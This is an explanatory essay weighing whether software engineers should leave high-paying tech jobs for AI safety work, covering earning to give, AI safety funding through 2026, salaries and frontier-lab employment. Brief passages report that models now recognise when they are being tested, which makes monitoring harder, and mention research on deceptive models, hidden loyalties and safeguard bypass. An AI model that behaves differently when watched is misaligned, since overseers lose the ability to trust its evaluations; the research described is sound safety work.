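# Whether software engineers should leave high-paying tech jobs for AI safety work

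## The choice, and how the advice changed as funding grew

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, which many people in the field think could include human extinction. Its jobs range from technical research to security, policy and operations, and many of them require programming skills. Programmers can also earn a lot elsewhere, so an engineer who worries about AI can help either by doing this work or by donating to fund it. The advice on which to choose has shifted several times since 2011.

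Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year at a large technology company, and a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities offers her a job at $150,000. If she accepts, she moves into direct work, a job whose own output should reduce the risk from AI. If she stays and donates $100,000 a year, she is earning to give, which means keeping a well-paid job in order to donate a substantial part of the income. The pay cut can be smaller. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds the field, lists engineering posts at $250,000 to $350,000 at Survival and Flourishing Corp, which organises grant rounds.

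Comparing the two options requires estimating the counterfactual impact of each, which is the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened without her. If the nonprofit had another applicant nearly as good, hiring her adds little more than the difference between what the two would contribute. Similarly, if a large foundation would have paid for the project anyway, her $100,000 donation mainly frees $100,000 of the foundation's money for whatever it would fund next.

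A lot then depends on whether the nonprofit is short of people or money. Much of the debate over this career choice has taken place within effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, an explainer on the EA Forum, describes two hypothetical organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has spent a year failing to find anyone suitable to hire. The other has under $1 million, just covers its costs, and has had to turn good applicants away. The first is talent-constrained and the second is funding-constrained. *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a sharper definition, under which a cause is short of a given kind of talent if one more paid worker of that kind would produce much more progress than extra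 funding equal to the worker's salary.

The threshold for the engineer is somewhat higher than that. If she stays in her job and donates to the nonprofit, and it leaves the post empty, it has her $100,000 plus the $150,000 it would have paid her. Leaving is the better choice only if her work there would be worth more than $250,000 a year of extra funding.

### From earning to give to talent gaps

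80,000 Hours launched in 2011 and became known for the idea of earning to give. The case for it relied on replaceability. Someone who takes a charity job often displaces an applicant who would have done it almost as well, whereas the person displaced from a highly paid job would probably have donated little. One large salary can also pay for several charity workers. 80,000 Hours (2015) conceded that it had "led with the idea of earning to give very heavily as a marketing strategy", and that it had once believed a large proportion of people should aim to earn to give for the long term. It regretted the emphasis because it had underestimated how firmly the idea would stick.

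By July 2015 the view inside the charity had changed a great deal. Four staff members answered a straw poll on what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their answers were 10, 15, 15 and 20%. One reason was that effective altruist organisations generally reported more trouble finding people than money. Existing donors were also doing well, with some already able to pay several salaries each, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, planned to spend most of a multi-billion-dollar fortune over 30 to 40 years. Research on the responsible development of AI, very obscure a couple of years earlier, had attracted millions of dollars from Elon Musk and from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of Good Ventures' partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell.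 80,000 Hours cautioned, reasonably in hindsight, that the shortage of talent might be temporary, because a field as small as AI safety could start new activities and absorb much more money.

Hurford disagreed in an August 2015 reply, *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people...*, putting the right share closer to 50%, and perhaps as high as 80%. That November, 80,000 Hours described the main support for a figure in that range as the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which needs only a couple of people to run and can absorb millions of dollars. If other causes were similar, the movement might want four donors for every direct worker. 80,000 Hours answered that GiveWell had picked the foundation because money was its bottleneck, so it did not represent causes in general. That seems right, and it matters here because AI safety research is very different from providing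 bed nets.

AI safety was one of the charity's examples of a talent gap. Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining high-quality proposals needed. Two academic centres had raised large grants and might not be able to fill their posts. The charity argued that higher salaries would not help much, because few people wanted to do the research and the skills took years to acquire. Funders also have a hard time telling whether computer scientists with no interest in the problem are making progress on it, so in practice they have to find people who care. 80,000 Hours still recommended earning to give to some readers, and many senior software engineers could have been among them. These readers included people with an unusually good fit for a very lucrative career and people already partway down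 the path and doing well.

The word "talent" also misled readers, who took it to mean that any capable person would do. In late 2018, 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* clarified that problem areas lack specific skills and are rarely short of talent in general. This matters for engineers because a field can badly need research leads and still have no opening for another good backend developer.

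In July 2021 Benjamin Todd, the founder and president of 80,000 Hours, estimated in the organization's *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes of all kinds, while the movement had only roughly 7,400 active members. He warned that the funding total could easily be off by $10 billion. Actual giving was far smaller, about $420 million a year.

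Todd illustrated the problem with deliberately rough figures. He assumed that in 2015 there was $10 billion and 2,500 people, that donors employed 30% of them, and that each cost $100,000 a year. The wage bill would be $75 million a year. Money invested for the long run can yield about 2% a year indefinitely, which here is $200 million, so $125 million a year would be left with nobody to spend it on. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, the wage bill would be $225 million and the yield $1 billion, leaving a surplus of $775 million. He called this surplus the funding overhang.

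Todd therefore advised people early in their careers to look very seriously at other options before earning to give. He thought those already doing it should consider switching, especially if they had no realistic chance of an enormous payout. He would typically have preferred one more suitable person in a supporting role, which could include machine learning engineering, to one more donor giving between $400,000 and $4 million a year. The engineer with $100,000 to give falls well short of that range. But these were personal judgements, with what he called huge variance depending on fit. He also estimated that there were perhaps 240 supporting jobs a year for about 1,000 people looking to start in them.

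### FTX and the years after

Todd's $46 billion figure included $16.5 billion that belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known example of earning to give, and 80,000 Hours had featured him as a model. Todd had noted that FTX's value could easily fall by 80%.

The money changed the mood of the movement for a while. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a later EA Forum post, collects complaints from spring 2022 about lavish spending and about applicants who feigned interest to get grants. Then FTX collapsed, and on 10 November 2022 the staff of the FTX Future Fund, one of its philanthropic arms, resigned together. In their open letter, quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be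 unable to honor." A commenter on the forum post put the fund's total awards at $150 million to $200 million, and said that some went to bioscience firms with no clear link to the movement and that recipients returned part of the money.

Without FTX, Todd's table still shows about $30 billion, which by his own arithmetic would have covered the wage bill more than twice over. Money was nevertheless short in 2023 and 2024, because projects seeking grants depend on what donors give that year, and this was a small fraction of what they had committed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, organised $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024, according to Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, a common source of small grants to individuals, gave $5 million to $6 million a year. Open Philanthropy was the only much larger funder. It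 committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and training people for the field, about the same amount as the Future Fund's lost awards.

Although each remaining donor now counted for more, the changes that 80,000 Hours (2023) announced in May 2023 made its advice more sceptical of highly ambitious earning to give, without ruling it out. The charity also recast Bankman-Fried as a negative example and wrote at more length about the risks of harm and corruption. Its worry was about what pursuing a vast fortune does to people, which has little bearing on a salaried engineer who gives away a quarter of her pay. The charity also removed founding a new project from its list of priority paths, partly because funding had become harder to get and partly because so many new projects had already started.

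The next shift came from views about AI itself. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and saw a limited period in which to act before laws and norms settled. It suggested that readers ask whether their plans fit their own best guess about when AGI would arrive, and whether they should aim for results sooner. If AGI could arrive by 2030, a plan to earn for fifteen years and give at the end looks poor, though a plan to earn and give immediately does not. Critics in the comments regretted the loss of a broad careers service, and one argued that nuclear and biosecurity work would matter even if AGI were five years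 off. 80,000 Hours also said that not everyone trying to do good with a career should work on AI.

### How much money there is now

The AI safety field had very little funding in its early years. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at two institutes, then $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. The usual figure for 2017 is about $9 million. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* attributes that figure to the same 2017 research, but the version on the AI Impacts site forecasts a similar amount, $10.5 million, and describes its data for that year as "a very loose guess".

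Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave over $400 million to AI safety that year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. 80,000 Hours got the figure from Coefficient, which is also 80,000 Hours' main funder. Manifund reaches $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for 2025, counting only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. On that narrower count, Coefficient expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. Some of these commitments run for several years, such as more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research, so not all of the money will be spent on salaries and computers in 2026. Coefficient also reports that staff time limits its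 growth more than money does.

Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 sets the other funders beside it.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate; over $130m in preparation in June, no list of grantees by November |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target from a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
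| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit, across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Plan in a job advertisement; over $60m raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communication; another Manifund estimate is $25m |
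| Five smaller funders | about $17m | about $53m | Mixture of estimates and part-year totals |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, which is probably too high. Some money is counted twice, such as when Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants, or when the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives through Manifund. Manifund thinks the double counting is too small to matter much. The rough estimates are a bigger problem, since those for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview make up $450 million of the total. The table also has more rows than independent sources of money. Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and helps fund Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from other donors that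 year, but across all causes.

Even with a generous discount, a private donor's gift is now a much smaller share of the field's spending. A gift of $100,000 would have been about 1% of the total in 2017, but it is roughly one part in 18,000 of the 2026 total. These shares don't measure how well she could place the money, and a small gift to something the large funders won't support may still do a lot. But it is now harder to argue that the field as a whole needs her money.

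### The Anthropic listing

A much larger sum may follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale brought in $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing, and at that price the whole company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

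The pledge has weak legal force. Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator calls the founders' promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided the timing, amounts or recipients. A lockup, the period after a listing when insiders may not sell, also prevents them from selling their shares for up to 365 days from 18 November 2026. It could end earlier, after the company reports its third-quarter results for 2027, and the founders may be able to sell some shares at around 180 days.

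Two other channels account for about $144 billion more at the closing price of 23 November. One is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns. The company has contributed 5% of its shares to the fund, with no timetable for paying anything out. The other consists of shares that employees have pledged and the company matches, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Most holders face a lockup of up to 180 days, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. Some of the gifts will then go into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity and have no minimum yearly payout. The totals also change with the share price, which opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and was $87.64 two sessions later.

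These sums are for charity of every kind. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes nonprofits in global health and animal welfare preparing to ask for a share, and at least one founder plans a gift to a US children's savings programme. Anthropic's own commitments so far include $200 million for work on AI and the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Outside its charitable giving, the company has given $40 million this year to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

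Nobody has published a firm figure for how much will go to AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, whose estimate 80,000 Hours cites, expects Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation to generate $37 billion to $100 billion a year in giving to all causes. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, that would be $1.85 billion a year, as much as all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. That share seems plausible because hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI care about the subject. But it is still a guess about what newly rich people will do with shares that most of them cannot yet sell, and an engineer deciding this winter has reason to treat it as cautiously as Todd's $16.5 billion from FTX should have been treated.

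## The case for leaving to work on safety directly

People who advise engineers to leave point to the growth in funding. If the field now lacks skilled people more than money, another $100,000 changes little, while one capable engineer can build something that money alone could not. By leaving, the engineer earning $400,000 would be betting that a year of her work is worth more to the nonprofit than $250,000 of extra funding.

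That argument holds only if the field has plenty of money and is short of software engineers in particular. Its need for them is fairly recent.

### Why safety research came to need engineers

For years, safety researchers mostly reasoned about systems that did not exist yet, so they had little to test their predictions on. They could finally run experiments after May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. In November 2021, an engineer at Anthropic wrote in a public appeal for recruits that GPT-3 might not be a threat itself, but might already have some of the faults that people feared in later systems, and that fixing them in GPT-3 might help fix them later.

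The experiments needed a lot of custom software. Even the smaller projects had several hundred thousand lines of code, and the largest had millions. Few people in the field had learned to manage codebases that large. In an older kind of research organisation, a scientist wrote a rough prototype and handed it to engineers to clean up. With large models, even the prototype took serious engineering, so Anthropic drew no hard line between scientists and engineers. The appeal described a shortage of great engineers as the main limit on the company's safety work and reported that several other safety groups felt the same.

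It also said that readers should apply immediately if they had a thoughtful view of where AI was heading and could write a substantial pull request for a major machine learning library, such as PyTorch. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which the code's maintainers review before accepting. Writing one was close to what Anthropic's engineers did all day. Readers who could learn to do this with a month or two of effort were close enough to take an interest.

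A career review of software engineering that 80,000 Hours published in February 2022 came to a similar conclusion. It rejected three "myths": that safety engineers need a background in machine learning, that the only useful software skill outside AI safety is front-end web development, and that effective organisations pay far less than top companies. It recommended expertise in distributed systems, numerical systems or security. Experiments on very large models could cost millions of dollars each, so an engineer who made them slightly more efficient could save a lot of money.

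Chris Olah of Anthropic had argued that a systems researcher there could easily raise the company's efficiency by at least 10%. Many organisations had budgets in the tens of millions, so 80,000 Hours concluded that even someone earning over $1 million a year might do more good by leaving. On a budget of $30 million, a 10% gain is worth $3 million a year, and the engineer in the example would pass her $250,000 threshold with a gain of less than 1%. But Olah was describing a specialised post at one company, and an engineer who maintains a small charity's website works with a far smaller budget.

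Both documents are now mainly of historical interest, and they were not fully independent, since the person who wrote the Anthropic appeal also helped with the review. The appeal was also a recruitment advertisement. Around the same time, Redwood Research had about 500 applicants for 30 places on a training programme and turned away many who seemed very promising, so there was no general shortage of programmers who wanted to help.

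### One engineer who left

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, rejoined Google in 2017 to earn money to donate. He already suspected that he could do more good another way, but he had found nothing else that suited him. In *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2022), he announced that he was leaving for a project that would sequence genetic material from wastewater to catch future pandemics early. The project was in biosecurity rather than AI safety, but the reasoning was the same. In a note from 31 March 2022, included in the timeline he published, he wrote that he was again considering something other than earning to give because the effective altruism movement had so much more money.

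Kaufman's personal fit, meaning how well he was likely to do in a role compared with others who could fill it, had also changed. A friend at 80,000 Hours suggested that he could do useful biosecurity work in person in Boston. He spent April and May reading and talking to people in the field, and had three strong options by 23 May. He gave notice the next day, before choosing among them, and started his new job on 13 June.

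He also kept donating. His household had pledged 30% of its income and ended up giving 50% that year. This weakens the usual framing of the choice, because an engineer who moves to a job with a decent salary gives up only part of what she could donate. His case also shows that the argument from plentiful money relies on funding that can disappear. FTX collapsed five months after he left Google, and some of the money that had prompted him to reconsider was lost.

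### The argument since 2025

More recent versions of the case include the claim that safety work has broadened. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that July that there is now probably a way to use almost any skill. A few years earlier, helping usually meant theorising or trying to persuade people that the risk was real, and it was hard to tell whether either was working. Karnofsky listed 39 projects he wanted to see, many with clear goals, including training deliberately deceptive models to learn how to detect deception, building filters that stop users from getting around a model's safeguards, and preventing anyone from planting hidden loyalties in a model during training. People with legal, policy, security and operations skills could also contribute.

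Karnofsky thought it would be "insane" for people who worry about AI not to at least look for such a job. This is good advice, since looking takes little effort. A list of projects shows that there is work to do, but an engineer also needs an organisation that will hire her to do it, or a grant to start one.

The funding argument also became more specific. One widely shared version, from February 2026, suggested that doubling a cause's funding might halve the cost-effectiveness of its next best opportunity. This would happen if each doubling added the same amount of good (a logarithmic relationship), which would make the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to total funding. The funders that Manifund tracks gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, so under this rule the engineer's $100,000 would now do roughly as much good as $30,000 did in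 2025.

That calculation could easily be wrong, because the 2026 total is probably too high and the rule is a guess about how quickly good opportunities run out. If new organisations appear as fast as new money, the value of a donation falls more slowly. Advocates of leaving accept this and conclude that starting such organisations is among the most valuable things a person can do. They add that people who move now will have experience by the time the money arrives and senior posts become hard to fill.

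Funders have begun to pay for moves into AI safety work. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving opened a call for founders in September 2026, with funding that starts at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million for organisations ready to grow. BlueDot Impact offers grants of up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and decides in 12 days on average. An engineer who needs several months to retrain may not have to live on savings.

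### How large the pay cut is

Salaries in safety jobs vary so much that an engineer who leaves a high-paying tech job can take a severe pay cut or almost none. Nonprofits, government institutes and frontier labs are all hiring. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests whether frontier models threaten humanity, posted two engineering jobs in March and advertised a third in the undated *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. Survival and Flourishing Corp was still looking for engineers in November. The AI Security Institute, the British government's research body for AI risks, took applications until the end of September for its *Misuse Red Team*, which tries to break the safeguards on AI models. Anthropic advertised the same safety job in two cities, in *Research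 Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026).

| Employer | Job | Place | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Infrastructure engineer | Berkeley | $285,548–428,581 |
| METR | Member of technical staff | Berkeley | $285,548–503,116 |
| METR | Application security engineer | Berkeley | $328,000–579,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Corp | Full-stack engineer | Remote | $250,000–350,000 |
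| Anthropic | Alignment research engineer or scientist | San Francisco | $350,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment research engineer or scientist | London | £250,000–270,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Research engineer or scientist | London | £65,000–145,000 |

An engineer whose total pay is $400,000 could move to METR without a pay cut if it placed her near the top of its range. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs. But the jobs are demanding, and the infrastructure post requires at least eight years of professional experience with cloud systems. METR also can't offer equity, which makes up a large part of pay at the labs and at big technology companies.

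The gap is much wider in London. The AI Security Institute pays its most senior recruits £145,000 plus about £21,600 in pension contributions, a total more than £80,000 below Anthropic's lowest advertised salary for a comparable job. Engineers who accept the lower pay get access to unreleased models and direct contact with ministers' offices.

Besides giving up salary, engineers who leave may lose equity and be promoted more slowly. In a comment on the 80,000 Hours review, a Google engineer and hiring manager with more than ten years at the company estimated that these losses would total about $2 million over a career for someone who left for a new organisation and came back two years later after it failed. The engineer based the estimate on intuition rather than data, and it applies to someone near the top of the profession.

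Higher pay makes leaving easier for the engineer, but her work then has to do more good to justify the move. Suppose METR pays her $350,000 and, with the same living costs and ignoring taxes, she can still donate $50,000 a year. If she had stayed and the post had remained empty, METR would have had her $100,000 donation and the unspent $350,000. Her work now has to be worth more than $400,000 of extra funding, compared with $250,000 in the original example. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because $400,000 is only $50,000 more than her salary, and an employer that offers $350,000 presumably thinks the work is worth at least that much.

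### The dispute over frontier labs

The labs offer the highest total pay, but some people in the field think that nobody who worries about AI should work at one. These companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable. Anyone who believes that nobody yet knows how to control a superhuman system will see faster progress towards one as harmful, whatever else the company does. On this view, the work of safety teams can also do harm by speeding up that progress. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers developed it as a way to control models, and it also made chatbots much easier to sell.

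A separate criticism is that the labs would do much of their safety work anyway. Safety protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so a profit-seeking company will spend on safety until another dollar would earn at least as much if spent on capabilities. If a committed engineer joins and does some of that work unusually well or cheaply, the company reaches the level of safety it wanted for less and can spend the savings on building stronger models. In this simple model, the engineer adds almost no safety and slightly speeds up the race. The same reasoning applies to nonprofits whose research the labs would otherwise have funded.

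The model's proponents acknowledge that it doesn't cover work that reduces the risk of catastrophe without helping the business, and that it matters whether the people doing safety work care about the outcome or only about looking safe. The two criticisms also conflict somewhat. If the company can easily replace a safety engineer, it can probably also replace an engineer who builds more capable models, and then neither makes much difference. 80,000 Hours has rejected replaceability as an excuse for taking harmful jobs, because a company offers a job to the person it expects to do the work best, and high salaries suggest that it can't easily find a replacement.

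The careers charity's answer, which it revised in 2024, is that "it's complicated". It advises against work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, and thinks this rules out the vast majority of jobs at these companies unless the applicant has great trust in their leaders. But it thinks some safety, policy and security jobs there are among the most valuable anywhere. Staff have access to stronger models, more computing power and the people who set company policy. Security work also seems useful at any lab, even a careless one, because it would be bad for thieves to get a powerful model.

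This distinction is harder for software engineers to apply than for researchers. Someone who studies deception in models can see what the research is for. An infrastructure engineer may maintain systems used for both safety experiments and commercial training runs, and the 10% efficiency gain that Olah described would help both. She would need to ask which teams will use her work, and to check again if the company moves her. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles.

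Karnofsky told Wiblin that he thinks too many AI companies either don't believe in the risk or don't mind it, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. He said critics also wrongly assume that the companies would all prefer to slow down, in which case joining one would make the problem worse. If everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only a little. Meanwhile, a safety-minded company at the frontier can develop cheap precautions that others adopt. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, has a large financial stake in the company, and said that he is not a neutral party.

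The record partly supports each side. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its precautions to its models' abilities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones, and 80,000 Hours believes Anthropic influenced them. However, OpenAI dissolved a team working on the control of superhuman AI after publicly promising it a fifth of the company's computing power. Several senior safety staff left in 2024, complaining of a lack of support, reportedly including access to that computing power.

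A philosopher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, to help decide what character and values its Claude models should have, defended the move. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, build superintelligence with current knowledge. He still judged Anthropic to be good for the world on balance, because he thought it was more likely than its rivals to do useful things that only a frontier company can do, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the strongest models and sharing the results. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he didn't think his decision to join depended on it, because a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall.

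That last step seems right, but it justifies taking particular jobs, not working at labs in general. His role was rare and closely suited his background. He also accepted that Anthropic might already be taking too much of the field's talent, and that joining would add to the problem. For an engineer with an offer from METR at similar base pay, that risk is a reason to prefer the nonprofit.

Owning shares also affects employees' judgement, perhaps without their noticing, because they lose money if the company puts safety ahead of growth. The philosopher decided to accept his shares for now, partly because he could donate some of the proceeds, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. Others have suggested that lab employees give away at least the difference between their pay and what a nonprofit would pay them, so that they can't mistake wanting the money for believing in the work.

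Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 after four months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he left two months before any of his equity vested. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to do so, and that exaggerated fears of OpenAI and China were helping to justify going faster. He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor.

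His departure shows that an employee can give up a large sum over these concerns, although he left before he owned the shares. Axios notes that he also still has equity in OpenAI, his former employer. Leaving is likely to be harder for someone who has stayed several years and needs the salary to pay a mortgage. 80,000 Hours advises people who join a lab to keep enough savings to quit and to stay close to friends whose income doesn't depend on the company.

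## The case for keeping the job and donating

Most competent engineers are not among the best candidates for scarce AI safety jobs. An engineer who takes a job that a similar applicant would have filled adds little to the field. If she keeps her current job and donates, she takes nobody's place, and her money may pay for work that would not otherwise happen.

The blogger Celeste makes this case in *have we forgotten about earning to give*. At a conference in Amsterdam she saw many people who wanted a "job in EA", and she wondered why they expected to be unusually good at one. Modern economies are productive because people specialise, and she thinks doing good should work the same way, with people getting good at something well paid and then donating. She considers money the strongest tool available to anyone who isn't "a genius or a saint".

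Celeste's example is a London tech worker who spends about 45,000 a year (the post mixes euros and dollars). After-tax pay of 55,000 leaves 10,000 to donate, and 100,000 leaves 55,000. Because living costs stay the same, donations grow more than fivefold while pay less than doubles. This is a good reason for committed donors to concentrate on their careers, as long as they don't start spending the raises. But in a footnote Celeste calls AI safety "kind of an exception", because it needs very good people and money can't simply solve that. Her argument therefore fits an average engineer better than an excellent one.

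A computer science student on the EA Forum read that there were about 70 AI safety roles in 2023 and decided to work in software and pay for several researchers who would otherwise have chosen another field. Someone replied that the British AI Security Institute alone employs more than 50 technical staff, so the count was probably out of date. Donations can create jobs if organisations are turning people away for lack of money. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, finds that research groups lack senior people to supervise juniors, which donations do little to fix.

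The Google engineer who put the cost of leaving at $2 million also estimated that a top performer who stays in big tech has a 40–60% chance of being able to donate over $1 million a year in the last ten years of a career, and about a 70% chance of retiring at 50 and then working for good causes for little or no pay. The engineer gave a new effective altruist organisation perhaps a 20% chance of surviving five years and being effective. The engineer would want at least five hours with a founder before giving up a secure job, and doubted that a founder with hundreds of applicants could spare that much time. These odds are intuitions about people near the top of the profession, and most of the benefit of staying comes decades into a career.

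### Why billions can leave projects unfunded

A donation can pay for work that a large funder would otherwise have funded, and this is likely to happen often because funders expect to give about $1.85 billion this year. People who favour donating reply that much of that money reaches projects slowly.

Somebody has to investigate each grant, and Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety (*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*). In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. The organisation's recent growth supports this view. Its technical safety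 team tripled in size, its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and the team thought each dollar did about as much good as before.

Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and some readers doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. One assumed the field had 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or a manageable-sounding 28 workers per grantmaker. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that the field is probably larger, that the count should cover people who could work on safety if funded, and that finding founders for new projects takes far more time than judging applications. That seems right, but it means the shortage is partly a choice, since Coefficient closed one open call for proposals to give its staff more time for the slower work.

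The blogger Scott Alexander asked why good groups still had funding gaps, and named five, including METR, that he thought could make good use of another $10 million. He also noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigating. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a group that Coefficient rates highly may still need money. Some groups want more than one funder, and an outside gift makes them more independent. Others have grown since their last grant or are waiting for a review, so a gift lets them act sooner. The rest would use more money productively, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, so a donor who fills that gap should expect to achieve less per dollar than Coefficient does. An engineer reading an appeal for funds will rarely know which of these reasons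 applies.

Coefficient probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money, so its preferences leave gaps in funding. Its main backer, Good Ventures, has stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Coefficient has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar in the area. At that rate, an engineer's $100,000 donation to these projects would do as much good as $200,000 to $500,000 of Good Ventures' money.

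She may have trouble getting that rate. The estimate comes from an organisation that wants more donors, and according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient uses its website to seek people who want to give over $250,000 a year. If she gives to a smaller fund, her donation may have to wait until the same few grantmakers can allocate it. She could assess projects herself, which would add to the number of evaluators as well as the funding. But 80,000 Hours warns that experienced funders may have passed over a project for good reasons, and she would have to find those reasons in her spare time.

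### Where a salaried donor still has an edge

Political work is the clearest example. Under US tax law, gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity are tax-deductible, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit and do some campaigning, but its donors get no deduction. Large foundations can easily cover a charity's shortfall but face restrictions on giving to a 501(c)(4). Eevee (2025), in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, gives this as the reason for individuals to support 501(c)(4)s.

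A 2026 forum post, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, makes the same case with figures. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while eleven big technology companies spent over $105 million. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since those companies also lobby on matters other than AI. The post also explains how to compare gifts to charities and lobbying groups by what they cost the donor. From 2026, the first 0.5% of income given to charity earns no federal deduction, which is $2,000 on an income of $400,000. If an engineer with that income itemises deductions and pays tax at 35%, a $100,000 gift to a charity saves her $34,300 in tax. She could give $65,700 to a lobbying group for the same cost. Before state taxes, the group would have to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar as the charity to be the better choice.

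Michael Dickens, an individual donor who publishes his reasoning, also favours policy and advocacy. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he calls them much more neglected than technical research. But he replied to the post that a group's legal category matters less than the work it does. Several advocacy groups that can take deductible gifts, such as PauseAI and Palisade, are also short of money, because most large funders avoid the subject. He added that outsiders have trouble telling which lobbyists are good. Some large donors do fund lobbying groups. Coefficient gave $3 million to one in 2024, and Anthropic gave $20 million to another, Public First Action.

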